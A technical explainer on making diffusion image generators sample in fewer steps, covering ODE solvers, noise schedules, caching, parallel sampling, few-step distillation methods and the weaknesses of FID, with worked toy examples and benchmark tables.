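Heun's method, which Karras and colleagues adopted, corrects for the change in velocity that Euler's method ignores within a step. It takes an Euler step to a provisional state, runs the network there to get a second velocity, then retakes the step from the starting state using the average of the two velocities. The last step, to σ = 0, is an Euler step, because the velocity formula divides by σ and can't be evaluated there.

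The error in one step then shrinks with the cube of the step length instead of the square. *Formalizing the Sampling Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models via Adaptive Solvers* (2026) derives the main part of Heun's error, which is at most one twelfth of the cube of the step length times the largest second derivative of the velocity along the path. That part would be zero if the velocity changed at a constant rate.

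A multistep solver gets a similar correction without the extra evaluation. The sampler has already run the network at the previous noise level, so it can keep that output and use the difference between the two outputs to estimate how D is changing. If every step reduces σ by the same factor, the rule is to replace D in the Euler update by

D + ½(D − D_previous)

which extrapolates the denoiser's output half a step ahead.

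The methods are compared on the two-point dataset, starting at x = 1, σ = 1 and moving to σ = 0.5. The exact path ends at x = 0.972. For the multistep row, the sampler has stored the output D = 0.346 from σ = 2 on the same path. The current output is D = 0.762, so the extrapolated output is 0.969.

| Method | New evaluations | State at σ = 0.5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Euler step | 1 | 0.881 | 0.091 |
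| Two Euler steps | 2 | 0.938 | 0.034 |
| One Heun step | 2 | 0.999 | 0.028 |
| One multistep update | 1 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

The corrections work only if the steps are short enough. Over the long step from x = 8 at σ = 10 to σ = 1, the exact answer is 1.22, but Euler's method gives 0.87 and Heun's gives 3.67. Heun's method averages the velocities at the two ends of the step, and this average is too low because the velocity stays high for most of the step and drops near the end.

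*DPM-Solver* (2022) removes another source of error. In DDPM's formulation, the image fades as the noise grows, so the sampler must also rescale x at every step. General-purpose solvers approximate this rescaling, even though it follows a known formula. DPM-Solver computes it exactly and approximates only the network's contribution. On CIFAR-10 with 12 network evaluations, its second-order version reached an FID of 5.28, against 16.40 for a textbook second-order method. DDIM is the first-order version of DPM-Solver, which explains why it beat plain Euler steps in that formulation.

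### Guidance made the fast solvers unstable

These results were for generation without a prompt or with weak guidance. Strong guidance makes the output change faster from step to step. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *DPM-Solver++*, tested the existing fast solvers on ImageNet pictures, using 15 evaluations and a guidance strength of 8. All of them did worse than DDIM, and the images got worse as the solver's order increased.

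To fix this, Lu and colleagues extrapolated the estimated clean image instead of the estimated noise, clipped estimates that fell outside the range of valid pixel values, and used the multistep rule. With 20 evaluations, a solver that needs two per step can take only 10 steps, while a multistep solver, which needs one, can take 20 steps of half the length. Lai and colleagues add that the multistep rule avoids the higher derivatives that strong guidance amplifies. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the multistep version was slightly better at strong guidance, and the version with two evaluations per step was better at somewhat weaker guidance. Their solvers needed 15 to 20 steps where DDIM needed 100 to 250.

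They also found that FID can be misleading on Stable Diffusion, where every solver they tried scored between 15 and 16 after 10 steps, about as well as a fully converged run. They suspected that the decoder was turning unfinished latents into decent pictures, so they measured how far each latent was from the one a 999-step run reached from the same noise. By that measure, 15 to 20 steps of their solver matched the 50 steps that Stable Diffusion used by default.

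Most of the fall from a thousand steps to tens happened between 2020 and 2022. DDIM needed 50 steps to reach an FID of 4.67 on CIFAR-10, and DPM-Solver reached 4.65 with 12 evaluations of a network trained the same way. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) still gives 10 to 20 steps, or sometimes fewer, as the usual range for DPM-Solver, but many large generators run 28 to 50 steps by default. The generated image keeps changing as steps are added, well after FID has settled, as the comparisons between short and long FLUX runs showed.

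### Where to put the steps

A sampler with a fixed budget of steps also needs a schedule, the list of noise levels to visit. Karras and colleagues used

σ_i = (σ_max^(1/ρ) + (i/(N−1)) · (σ_min^(1/ρ) − σ_max^(1/ρ)))^ρ

for i from 0 to N − 1, followed by a final step to zero. Larger values of ρ put more of the steps at low noise. With ρ = 7 and their 18 steps from σ = 80, half of the noise levels lie below 2. Setting ρ to 3 would make the error about equal at every step, but images looked much better with ρ between 5 and 10, which suggests that errors made near the end do more damage.

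DPM-Solver spaces its steps evenly in the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Lu and colleagues found that even spacing in the model's own time variable worked best for guided, high-resolution images. None of these choices follows from theory alone, so it makes sense to search for a good schedule by computer.

Karras and colleagues also concluded that the schedule need not differ from one image to the next. In *Few-Step Diffusion Sampling Through Instance-Aware Discretizations*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this at very low step counts, starting with three Euler steps on a two-dimensional toy dataset. The best single schedule had a mean squared error of 0.0245. Optimising the three noise levels separately for each starting point halved the error to 0.0122.

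Optimising a schedule separately for every picture would take too much computation, so a small trained network produces one from the starting noise and the prompt. It also outputs small corrections to the noise level and to the scale of the diffusion model's output. Its training targets were 10,000 images generated with a 30-step sampler (10 steps for FLUX.1-dev). Training adjusted the small network to make short runs from the same noise match those images as closely as possible, while the diffusion model stayed fixed.

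The table gives FID at 3, 5 and 7 evaluations. The fixed schedule is the best of three hand-designed ones, except for FLUX.1-dev, where it is the model's default. The shared schedule is a single schedule found by computer search and used for all images.

| Images | Fixed schedule | Shared, learned | One per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 57.4 / 17.4 / 7.6 | 16.5 / 5.3 / 3.4 | 9.3 / 3.3 / 2.6 |
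| FFHQ faces, 64×64 | 72.3 / 17.5 / 8.8 | 23.9 / 8.6 / 4.7 | 17.7 / 6.9 / 3.9 |
| AFHQv2 animals, 64×64 | 40.2 / 9.0 / 4.7 | 17.9 / 6.1 / 2.8 | 10.2 / 3.5 / 2.4 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 44.9 / 15.5 / 8.6 | 27.8 / 11.6 / 5.6 | 19.0 / 7.3 / 4.9 |
| LSUN bedrooms, 256×256 | 42.0 / 6.4 / 4.4 | 14.6 / 5.9 / 4.3 | 12.4 / 5.0 / 3.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev, 512×512 | 64.5 / 30.1 / 22.6 | 56.8 / 28.5 / 22.8 | 44.4 / 24.9 / 22.7 |

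On the smaller models, most of the gain at three evaluations comes from using a learned schedule. Choosing a schedule for each image adds a smaller improvement, which shrinks as the number of steps grows. On the toy dataset, shared and per-image learned schedules performed nearly equally well by seven steps. This probably explains the disagreement with Karras and colleagues, who used 18 steps or more. On FLUX.1-dev, learned schedules did not improve FID at seven evaluations, though they did improve another measure of image quality.

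The method's small network took 8 minutes to train on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and 8 GPU-hours for FLUX.1-dev. Running it adds about 2% to the sampling time at five evaluations.

### Where quality collapses

In Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, FID with a fixed schedule rose from 5.4 at eight evaluations to 10 at six, 17 at five, 30 at four and 57 at three. The choice of solver made little difference at three evaluations, where three standard multistep solvers all scored between 57 and 69. Choosing a schedule for each image allowed two or three fewer evaluations before quality collapsed. With these schedules, FID was 2.3 at eight evaluations and 4.1 at four, but more than doubled at three.

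FLUX.1-dev's image quality dropped at a similar point. Even with the best schedules, its FID at three evaluations was about twice its value at seven, and its prompt-matching scores fell sharply between five evaluations and three. Below about four or five evaluations, the gaps between noise levels are too wide for better placement and extrapolation to make up for, so developers turn to distillation, which retrains the network to take larger steps.

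### Caching: reusing parts of the network's work

A diffusion transformer is a stack of blocks, 24 of them in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Each block takes a list of numbers for every patch of the image and adds something to it. Between neighbouring steps, the input changes only a little, and so does what many of the blocks add. Caching makes use of this similarity.

1. At one step, run every block. For a chosen run of blocks, say 3 to 8, store the difference between what comes out of block 8 and what went into block 3.
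2. At the next step, run blocks 1 and 2 as usual.
3. Skip blocks 3 to 8, and add the stored difference to the output of block 2.
4. Run the remaining blocks on the result.
5. After one or more such steps, run everything again and refresh the store.

If a sampler skips 18 of 24 blocks at every second step, it computes 30 of every 48 blocks and runs about 1.6 times faster. The loss of quality depends on how much the skipped blocks' contribution would have changed since the previous step.

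Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *1.x-Distill*, measured that loss in a hard case, a version of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium they had retrained to generate images in two steps. They found that the early blocks' contributions changed least between the two steps, and skipped six or eight of those blocks at the second step. They scored the images with HPSv2, a model that predicts which images people prefer. Higher scores are better.

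| Blocks skipped | Computation saved | HPSv2, cache added afterwards | HPSv2, retrained with the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| 6 of 48 | 12.5% | 30.9 | 32.3 |
| 8 of 48 | 16.7% | 29.6 | 31.7 |

Adding the cache without retraining sped up sampling by a factor of at most 1.2 and visibly damaged the images. Retraining with a small extra network, which predicts how the stored difference should change between steps, recovered most of the lost image quality.

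Caches that need no training, such as TeaCache and TaylorSeer, are meant for samplers with 30 to 50 steps, where neighbouring steps are much more alike. Li and colleagues describe them as very effective there. Their measurements show how quickly the similarity between steps disappears as the number of steps falls, and therefore don't show how much caching harms a normal 50-step model.

### Parallel sampling

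A parallel sampler, which guesses future states and then corrects them, can work as follows:

1. Guess the state at every noise level, for example by copying the starting noise.
2. Run the network on all the states at the same time, on as many GPUs as there are steps.
3. Recompute each state by starting from the initial noise and adding up all the velocity steps before it, using the new velocities.
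4. Repeat until the states stop changing.

After the first round, the state after step one is exactly what sequential sampling would have given, because it depends only on the starting noise. Each later round makes the next state exact too, so the method never needs more rounds than there are steps. It saves time when the later states settle early.

Suppose a 50-step run of FLUX.2-dev, at about one second per step, settled after 15 rounds. The wait would fall from about 51 seconds to 15, ignoring communication between the GPUs. The sampler would need 50 evaluations in the first round, 49 in the second and so on down to 36. The total of 645 is 13 times the computation for a 3.3-fold cut in waiting time. The extra computation makes sense if someone is waiting for the picture and GPUs are idle, but it uses far more electricity per image.

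A simpler form of parallelism is to run the two guidance passes on two GPUs. For a model such as Qwen-Image, this nearly halves the wait without adding evaluations.

### Cheaper evaluations

Working in a latent space reduces the computation needed for each evaluation. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Diffusion Models*, credit Stable Diffusion with pioneering this approach. Stable Diffusion 3 processes a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels as 4,096 patches, each two latent cells wide. If an encoder shrank each side by a factor of 32 instead of 8, and the transformer treated each cell as a patch, there would be 1,024 patches. Attention would need a sixteenth as much computation, and the rest of the network about a quarter as much. But each cell would have to hold much more detail, and a decoder can't restore what the encoder lost.

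Lighter attention compares fewer pairs of patches. The five-second clip from Wan's 14-billion-parameter video model has about 76,000 patches, in 21 compressed frames of 3,600 patches each. Comparing patches only within their own frame would cut comparisons by a factor of 21, but then nothing would keep the frames consistent with each other. Practical designs therefore keep some attention between frames and save less.

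Quantisation stores the network's weights with fewer bits. The same Wan model takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 14 at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits, which can determine whether it fits on a given GPU. Quantisation saves time only if the hardware does arithmetic faster at the lower precision. It also introduces rounding errors that affect every step.

### Which savings multiply

Sampling time is a fixed overhead plus steps × guidance passes × time per evaluation, so speed-ups from different factors multiply. Going from 50 steps to 20 with a better solver and halving the time per evaluation with a lighter network would together make denoising five times faster. The total speed-up would be smaller because the fixed overhead stays the same. GLM-Image takes 5.8 seconds at 50 steps, 1.4 of them fixed, so its total would fall to about 2.3 seconds, or about 2.5 times faster.

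Methods that rely on neighbouring steps being similar work less well together. A better solver or schedule removes the steps that were most alike, so a cache that barely affects quality at 50 steps damages it at two. Multistep solvers can also amplify caching errors, because the multistep rule multiplies the latest output by 1.5, along with any error the cache introduced there.

Parallel sampling offers less speedup as the number of steps falls. A four-step sampler can speed up by a factor of four at most, and its states are so far apart that early guesses at the later ones are likely to be poor. The gains from better solvers and better schedules also overlap. At seven evaluations on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues' per-image schedules lowered the FIDs of three solvers from 6.6–7.6 to 2.6–3.2. With those schedules, switching solvers would gain very little.

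## How are models trained to generate in one or a few steps?

Sampling in fewer than four or five network evaluations requires retraining the network to take larger steps. The dataset with only two members, +1 and −1, shows what such a network has to learn.

Samples keep their order as the noise falls, and this dataset is symmetric about zero, so every starting value above zero ends at +1 and every value below zero ends at −1. The perfect one-step generator is therefore sign(x), which is flat except for a jump from −1 to +1 at x = 0. The denoiser at σ = 10 is tanh(x/100), which is almost a straight line with a slope of 1/100 between −30 and 30, where nearly all starting values lie.

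A many-step sampler produces the sharp jump by applying many gentle functions one after another, while a one-step network must make the whole jump at once. Because the network is continuous, it can only approximate the jump with a steep slope. If that slope runs from x = −0.1 to x = 0.1, about 0.8% of samples land between the two data points.

A model can't learn to generate a sample from noise in one step through ordinary regression. If training paired random noise with randomly chosen examples and penalised the squared distance between output and example, the best output would be the average of the examples that could belong to that noise, which is what a denoiser already predicts. Methods for few-step generation differ mainly in the target they use instead.

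### Progressive distillation

Distillation trains a student network to reproduce in few steps what a teacher network does in many. Progressive distillation, which Tim Salimans and Jonathan Ho introduced in 2022, halves the number of steps again and again. The teacher takes two steps, from σ to σ′ and then to σ″, and arrives at x″. The student has to get there in one step. Rearranging Euler's update gives the output that would take it there:

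D_target = (x″ − (σ″/σ) · x) / (1 − σ″/σ)

The student is trained to minimize squared error against this target. Squared error leads a model to predict the average of the possible targets, but that isn't a problem here because the teacher's sampler is deterministic, so each x leads to only one x″.

On the two-point dataset, a teacher that steps from σ = 10 to 0.3 to 0 takes x = 8 to 1.00. The student's target at σ = 10 is therefore 1.00, whereas the denoiser's output there was 0.08. From x = 2 the same teacher ends at 0.71, which is not a data point, but the student is still trained to output it. The student therefore inherits the teacher's discretisation error and adds some error of its own.

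Once the student has converged, it becomes the teacher for the next round. Thirteen rounds of halving take a sampler from 8,192 steps to one. *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (2026), a survey, reports CIFAR-10 FIDs for this procedure of 2.57 at eight steps, 3.00 at four, 4.51 at two and 9.12 at one. Quality holds up well until the last halving or two. Li and colleagues also criticize the method for its high training cost and for the errors that accumulate from round to round.

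### Consistency models

Consistency models, introduced by Yang Song and others in 2023, are trained without the rounds. The network f(x, σ) learns to output the end of the trajectory that passes through x at noise level σ. In the two-point example, the exact path from x = 8 at σ = 10 passes through 1.22 at σ = 1 and 1.06 at σ = 0.3 and ends at 1, so f should be 1 at all three points.

Training enforces this agreement between neighbouring points. Take a noisy x, use the teacher to make one short step to x′ at a slightly lower noise level σ′, and reduce

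‖f(x, σ) − f⁻(x′, σ′)‖²

where f⁻ is a copy of the network that this update does not change. A network that always output zero would satisfy the condition perfectly, so the design also forces f(x, 0) = x. Correct answers then spread upwards from low noise, where they are easy, to high noise, where the network needs the jump.

The method also works without a teacher. The two neighbouring points are then y + σz and y + σ′z, where y is a training example and z is noise. The step between them doesn't follow the true trajectory for any single pair of y and z, but when σ and σ′ are close, the average step over all pairs that could have produced x = y + σz is the same step the teacher would take.

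On CIFAR-10, the distilled version reached an FID of 3.55 in one step and 2.93 in two, according to the survey. Progressive distillation, rerun for the same comparison, scored 8.34 and 5.58, and the version without a teacher scored 8.70 and 5.83. The teacher scored 2.04. Latent consistency models apply the method to Stable Diffusion's compressed images, with guidance built into the target, so the student needs only one network run per step. Training one to generate 768×768 images took about 32 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model.

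A consistency model can take more than one step by jumping to clean data, adding fresh noise at a lower level, and jumping again. *Align Your Flow* (2025) shows by analysis and experiment that quality eventually gets worse as more of these steps are added. An ordinary sampler's errors shrink as its steps get shorter, but each step of a consistency model is a full jump to clean data and has the error of a full jump.

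### Flow maps without a teacher

A flow map avoids this problem because it can jump between any two noise levels, including two that are close together. In the straight-path notation, where t = 1 is pure noise, let u(x_t, r, t) be the average velocity along the trajectory between t and an earlier, cleaner time r. Then

x_r = x_t − (t − r) · u(x_t, r, t)

is an exact jump. With r = 0 and t = 1 it produces a sample in one network run.

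Shortcut models train u with a halving rule inside a single network. A jump of length 2d must agree with two jumps of length d:

u(x_t, t − 2d, t) = ½ u(x_t, t − d, t) + ½ u(x_{t−d}, t − 2d, t − d)

where x_{t−d} is the state after the shorter jump. Ordinary flow matching supplies the velocity for jumps of length zero, and the rule builds longer jumps from shorter ones. This is close to progressive distillation, except that the network learns all jump lengths at once and serves as its own teacher.

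MeanFlow, which Zhengyang Geng and others introduced in 2025, replaces the halving with calculus. By definition, the average velocity times the length of the interval is the total distance moved:

(t − r) · u = ∫ v(x_τ, τ) dτ, taken from τ = r to τ = t

Now move t along the trajectory while keeping r fixed, and differentiate both sides. The left side gives u + (t − r) du/dt by the product rule, and the right side gives the velocity v at the upper end. Rearranged, this is the MeanFlow identity:

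u = v − (t − r) · du/dt

The same identity holds on the σ scale. From x = 8 at σ = 10, the exact path ends at 1, so the average velocity is (8 − 1)/10 = 0.700. The velocity at the start is 0.792, and the average velocity changes by 0.0092 per unit of σ along the path, so the identity also gives 0.792 − 10 × 0.0092 = 0.700.

Training replaces v with z − y, the velocity of one random pair, and uses the right-hand side as a fixed target for u. Squared error averages this target over pairs, and because the target is linear in the velocity, the average is the correct target. The derivative du/dt is the rate at which the network's output changes along the path, and software can compute it exactly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CrossFlow* that this adds about as much work as two ordinary runs of the network.

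Wang and colleagues also bring these methods under one formula. Their general target is

λ · x_t + (1/γ) ∫ v(x_τ, τ) dτ, taken from τ = t to τ = r

With λ = γ = 1, the network outputs the state at time r, and setting r = 0 makes it a consistency model. With λ = 0 and γ = r − t, it outputs MeanFlow's average velocity. The methods learn the same trajectories but differ in which quantity the network outputs and how they train the network to output it.

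*One-Forcing* (2026) points out that consistency distillation and related methods all assume trajectories smooth enough to compress. This assumption fails near x = 0 in the two-point example, where two starting points very close together can end at opposite data points.

### Matching the outputs instead of the path

Distribution matching distillation (DMD) trains the student so that its outputs, taken together, are distributed like the teacher's. The student doesn't have to follow the teacher's path from each starting noise, because a user who asks for a picture doesn't care which noise produced it. Training uses three networks: the student, the frozen teacher, and a second denoiser that trains continually on the student's outputs.

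1. Run the student on noise to get an output ŷ.
2. Add noise at a random level σ to get x = ŷ + σz.
3. Run both denoisers on x. The teacher gives D_real, and the other network gives D_fake.
4. Change the student's weights so that ŷ moves in the direction D_real − D_fake.
5. Train the second denoiser a little more on the student's new outputs.

Step 4 follows from the score formula, score = (D − x)/σ². The difference between the real and generated data scores is (D_real − D_fake)/σ², which points towards regions where the student generates too few samples.

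Suppose a student for the two-point dataset always outputs 0.08, so D_fake is 0.08 everywhere. At σ = 0.5 and x = 0.08, the teacher's denoiser gives tanh(0.32) = 0.31, so the update pushes the output up towards +1. Now suppose the student always outputs +1, so D_fake is 1 everywhere. At σ = 0.5 and x = 1, the teacher gives 0.999 and the update is almost zero. At σ = 3 and the same x, the teacher gives 0.11 and the update is large, so only the high-noise updates correct for the missing half of the data.

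Adversarial distillation gets the same direction from a classifier, as in a GAN. A discriminator C(x) estimates the probability that a noisy x came from real data. It trains to lower −log C(x) on real examples and −log(1 − C(x)) on the student's outputs, and the student trains to lower −log C(x) on its own outputs. The best possible discriminator is C = p_real/(p_real + p_fake), so

log(C/(1 − C)) = log p_real − log p_fake

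Its gradient is the difference of the two scores, which DMD computes with its two denoisers. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this in *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* to explain why the two methods can be combined without conflict. They then trained one-step ImageNet models with each method alone, using only part of the noise range. The table gives their FID.

| Range of t | Distribution matching | Adversarial |
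|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2.29 | 2.43 |
| 0.2 to 1 | 2.18 | 4.65 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 2.45 | 9.98 |
| 0 to 0.9 | 2.32 | 2.39 |
| 0 to 0.8 | 2.60 | 2.31 |

Distribution matching doesn't need the lowest noise levels, where the two denoisers nearly agree and their difference carries little information. Adversarial training does need them, because heavy noise makes real and generated images look the same to the discriminator. But adversarial training failed when it was limited to noise levels t below 0.7, which fits the usual explanation that a discriminator without enough noise relies on trivial differences and pushes the student to produce only a few outputs. Combining the two methods, with each used mostly at the noise levels that suit it, gave an FID of 1.39 in one step after 60 passes through the training set.

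Many systems first train the student to follow the teacher's path, then to match outputs. *AnimateDiff-Lightning* (2024) describes a version of this that adds a discriminator to progressive distillation. At first the discriminator also receives the noisy starting state, so the student must stay on the teacher's path. Later training removes that input, so the student can leave the path where this makes a better picture.

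### Drifting models

Drifting models, introduced by Mingyang Deng and others in 2026, have no noise levels and no time variable. The network maps noise to an output, and the movement happens during training. For each output x, training compares two weighted averages, one over real examples near x and one over the generator's own outputs near x:

drift(x) = average of nearby real examples − average of nearby generated outputs

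Training minimizes the squared distance between the model's output x and the target x + drift(x), which is held fixed. When the distribution of outputs matches the data distribution, the drift is zero everywhere, so training stops changing the outputs.

If the weights fall off like a bell curve of width σ, the average over the real examples is the optimal denoiser. The drift is then the same quantity as D_real − D_fake in distribution matching, but it is computed from a batch of examples instead of two trained networks. Suppose a generator for the two-point dataset produces +0.5 and −0.5 equally often, and the width is 1. At x = 0.5 the real average is 0.46 and the generated average is 0.12, so the target is 0.5 + 0.46 − 0.12 = 0.84. Repeating the calculation from there gives 1.02 and then 1.00.

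W-Flow, a related method, uses a different rule for moving the outputs. It calculates its updates in the feature spaces of pretrained image networks, according to *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (Xu and Wang, 2026). Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images are, so the choice of features largely determines which images count as neighbours.

### How close one step comes on ImageNet

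The usual test is to generate a 256-by-256-pixel image from one of ImageNet's 1,000 class labels. The figures below come from Xu and Wang, Peng and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues. The many-step models use 250 steps with guidance, which takes 500 network runs.

| Model | Training method | Network runs | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL/2 | flow matching | 500 | 2.06 |
| SiT-XL/2 + REPA | flow matching, with help from pretrained features | 500 | 1.42 |
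| GenFirst | flow matching, with a jointly trained autoencoder | 500 | 0.97 |
| MeanFlow-XL/2 | flow map, no teacher | 1 | 3.43 |
| Improved MeanFlow-XL/2 | flow map, no teacher | 1 | 1.72 |
| CrossFlow-XL | flow map plus adversarial loss, straight to pixels | 1 | 1.62 |
| Drifting-L/2 | drifting | 1 | 1.54 |
| FreeFlow-XL/2 | flow map distilled from a teacher, without data | 1 | 1.45 |
| Peng and colleagues' student | distribution matching plus adversarial | 1 | 1.39 |
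| W-Flow-XL/2 | moves outputs towards data in feature space | 1 | 1.29 |
| Xu and Wang's FiST | distillation, then adversarial | 2 | 1.15 |
| Xu and Wang's FiST | distillation, then adversarial | 3 | 1.11 |

One-step models have improved quickly. An earlier consistency model of this size, trained without a teacher, had a one-step FID of 34.24, and MeanFlow reached 3.43 in 2025. Every one-step model in the table except the original MeanFlow has a lower FID than plain SiT with 500 network runs, but GenFirst, a many-step model, has the lowest. The table leaves out models trained on a loss close to FID itself, some of which score lower still.

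In Peng and colleagues' work, the student slightly outperformed its teacher, SiT-XL/2 with REPA, with one network run, compared with the teacher's 500. It could do so because adversarial training compares the student's images with real photographs, so the teacher's errors don't limit the student.

The saving comes from running the network fewer times, not from making it smaller. SiT-XL/2 has about 675 million parameters and needs about 119 billion arithmetic operations per run. FiST has 677 million parameters, and its two runs take about 240 billion operations, roughly 250 times fewer than 500 runs of SiT. Smaller one-step models are also getting closer to the quality of large multi-step ones. The smallest CrossFlow, with 95 million parameters, scored 2.54 in one run, against 2.27 for the 675-million-parameter DiT in 500 runs. CrossFlow also generates pixels directly from latent noise, so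 it needs no decoder, which would otherwise take up a large part of the remaining time.

Training the student takes compute beyond that used to train the teacher. FiST used 40,000 steps of distillation and 20,000 of adversarial refinement, with 1,024 images per step, or about 48 passes through ImageNet. Refinement reduced the three-step student's FID from 5.23 to 1.11, but the result also depended on the distillation before it. With a tenth as much distillation, the student began refinement at an FID of 60.58 and reached only 1.69.

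The quality of the pretrained features mattered even more. The discriminator in FiST takes as input the features of a frozen SiT network. The method worked with REPA's features, but with plain SiT features throughout, refinement did not help and FID stayed above 8.

### Why FID is a weak judge of these models

FID summarises each set of images by the mean and the covariance of its features. For a single feature it reduces to

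FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If the feature is the number itself, the two-point dataset has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that samples from a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a perfect FID of 0, although most of its samples are not close to +1 or −1. Such a complete failure is unlikely with image features, which have thousands of dimensions, but FID still depends only on their mean and covariance.

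In 2026, some developers began training on this quantity directly. Jiawei Yang and others trained an improved MeanFlow model with an added loss that reduces the Fréchet distance in feature space, and its one-step FID fell from 1.72 to 0.72. Another model, which generates pixels directly and uses a similar loss, also scores 0.72. Both are well below GenFirst's 0.97 with 500 runs. A low FID from such a model shows that the optimisation worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the pictures look better than those of a model that never trained on the measure.

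Xu and Wang list these models separately and train FiST without any Fréchet loss. FiST still has the problem to some extent, because they report each version at the training checkpoint with the lowest FID. Most developers also choose the guidance strength that gives the lowest FID.

### A benchmark with matched settings

*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), from a laboratory at Harvard, tests eight models under the same conditions. Three are one-step flow maps trained without a teacher: MeanFlow, improved MeanFlow and SoFlow. The others are SiT, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev, and two models that work in the feature space of a pretrained image encoder (RAE and Scale-RAE). The benchmark runs them with 1 step and with 25, at a common guidance strength of 7 and at the strength preferred for each model. The exceptions are SoFlow, whose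 guidance strength is fixed, and SiT, whose solver sets the number of steps automatically.

Each model generated 50,000 images, one for every label in ImageNet's validation set. Besides FID, the benchmark reports the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a caption such as "a photo of a goldfish", and PickScore, which predicts how much people would like the image. These are the results at each model's preferred guidance strength:

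| Model | FID, 1 step | FID, 25 steps | CLIP, 1 step | CLIP, 25 steps | PickScore, 1 step | PickScore, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanFlow (small version) | 10.0 | 7.7 | 29.4 | 29.9 | 19.5 | 19.8 |
| Improved MeanFlow | 3.9 | 5.6 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| SoFlow | 4.0 | 11.6 | 30.0 | 31.0 | 20.0 | 20.7 |
| RAE | 302.8 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 30.3 | 18.7 | 20.4 |
| Scale-RAE | 317.6 | 22.0 | 20.4 | 30.0 | 16.9 | 21.1 |
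| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 186.0 | 20.1 | 24.5 | 32.1 | 18.6 | 22.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 197.0 | 25.7 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 |

The many-step models produce little more than noise or blur in one step, as expected from the two-point example. With one step, improved MeanFlow matched SiT's FID of 3.8. When the number of steps increased from 1 to 25, improved MeanFlow and SoFlow got worse on FID but better on CLIP and PickScore.

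The scores conflict because they measure different things. CLIP and PickScore are calculated one image at a time, so they can't detect missing variety. FID compares the whole collection with real photographs, so it worsens when the collection varies too little. Stronger guidance makes images more typical of their class and less varied. When the benchmark raised SiT's guidance strength from 1.5 to 7, FID worsened from 3.8 to 22.4, while CLIP improved from 30.0 to 31.3 and PickScore from 20.2 to 20.8. SoFlow's scores follow the same pattern between 1 and 25 steps, probably because its guidance is built into the weights and the extra steps apply it more strongly.

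FID also depends on how closely images resemble ImageNet specifically. Stable Diffusion and FLUX had the highest PickScores, but their FIDs were poor, partly because they were trained on captioned web images and the benchmark prompted them with only class names. The one-step models had low FIDs, but faces and fine details are distorted in the benchmark's sample images.

As a remedy, the benchmark proposes dividing FID by the square of the CLIP score or PickScore. The combined score ranks the models almost as FID does, because the FIDs of one-step improved MeanFlow and 25-step Stable Diffusion 3.5 differ by a factor of five, while the squares of their CLIP scores differ by only 13%.

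For its second, more useful dataset, twelve reviewers checked web images against ImageNet's labels and kept 25,252 in 757 classes. Measured against these images, one-step improved MeanFlow had an FID of 10.6, 25-step RAE 10.8 and SiT 10.2. RAE's lead on ImageNet's validation set, 2.6 against 3.9, disappeared on the web images.

### The loss of diversity

A common complaint about few-step models is that they produce nearly the same picture from different starting noise. On ImageNet, researchers estimate coverage with recall, the share of real images that have a close match among the generated ones in feature space. In Xu and Wang's comparison, two adversarially trained flow models with one and two steps had recalls of 0.56 and 0.55, against 0.59 for SiT with 500 network runs. FiST had the highest recall in the comparison, 0.69, so few-step generation doesn't always reduce recall. Its precision,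 the share of generated images that look like real ones, was 0.76, below its teacher's 0.80. Recall is measured over the whole dataset, so a model can score well and still give little variety for any single prompt.

Distribution matching tends to lose variety because it minimises a penalty called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages log(p_fake/p_real) over the student's own outputs. On the two-point dataset, a student that always outputs +1 and never −1 has a penalty of only log 2, about 0.69. The penalty is far larger for a student that puts some outputs between the points, because real data almost never fall there. The penalty is therefore smaller for leaving out a kind of picture than for drawing it badly.

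Li and colleagues found that guidance is another cause. Developers usually compute the teacher's half of the DMD update with strong guidance, so that the student learns to follow the prompt without a second network run. Suppose 75% of the data for one prompt lie at +1 and 25% at −1, while without a prompt the split is even. At high noise, each denoiser returns the mean of its data, which is 0.5 with the prompt and 0 without. With a guidance strength of 4, the guided output is 0 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.

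A mixture of +1 and −1 can't have a mean of 2. The closest the student can get is to output +1 every time, which loses the quarter of the data at −1. Guidance doesn't cause this loss at low noise, because near −1 both denoisers return −1, and so the guided result is −1 too.

Li and colleagues therefore turn guidance off in the teacher's half of the update above a chosen noise level. They keep it on below that level, where it sharpens detail and keeps images close to the prompt. In the example, the high-noise target becomes 0.5, which only the correct 75–25 mixture satisfies. Turning guidance down at every noise level would also preserve variety, but they found that it substantially reduced image quality.

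Li and colleagues also split the training into two stages. The distribution-matching stage concentrates on high noise, around t = 0.75, because too much training at low noise gave oversharpened images with odd colours. An adversarial stage then improves the detail. Its "real" examples are images that a many-step model made from the same starting noise. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with a cache that skips part of the second step, the model needs the equivalent of 1.67 network runs per image instead of 56. They report better quality and more variety than earlier few-step models, but reducing sampling to one step still damaged the images.

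The repair needs care because guidance provides much of the benefit of this kind of distillation. *MobileWan* (2026), which distilled a video model for phones, attributes most of distillation's effect to the term that guidance adds to the teacher's score, and treats the matching itself mainly as a stabiliser. Where in the sampling process variety disappears and what happens inside the network are separate questions.

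### Text-to-image and video models

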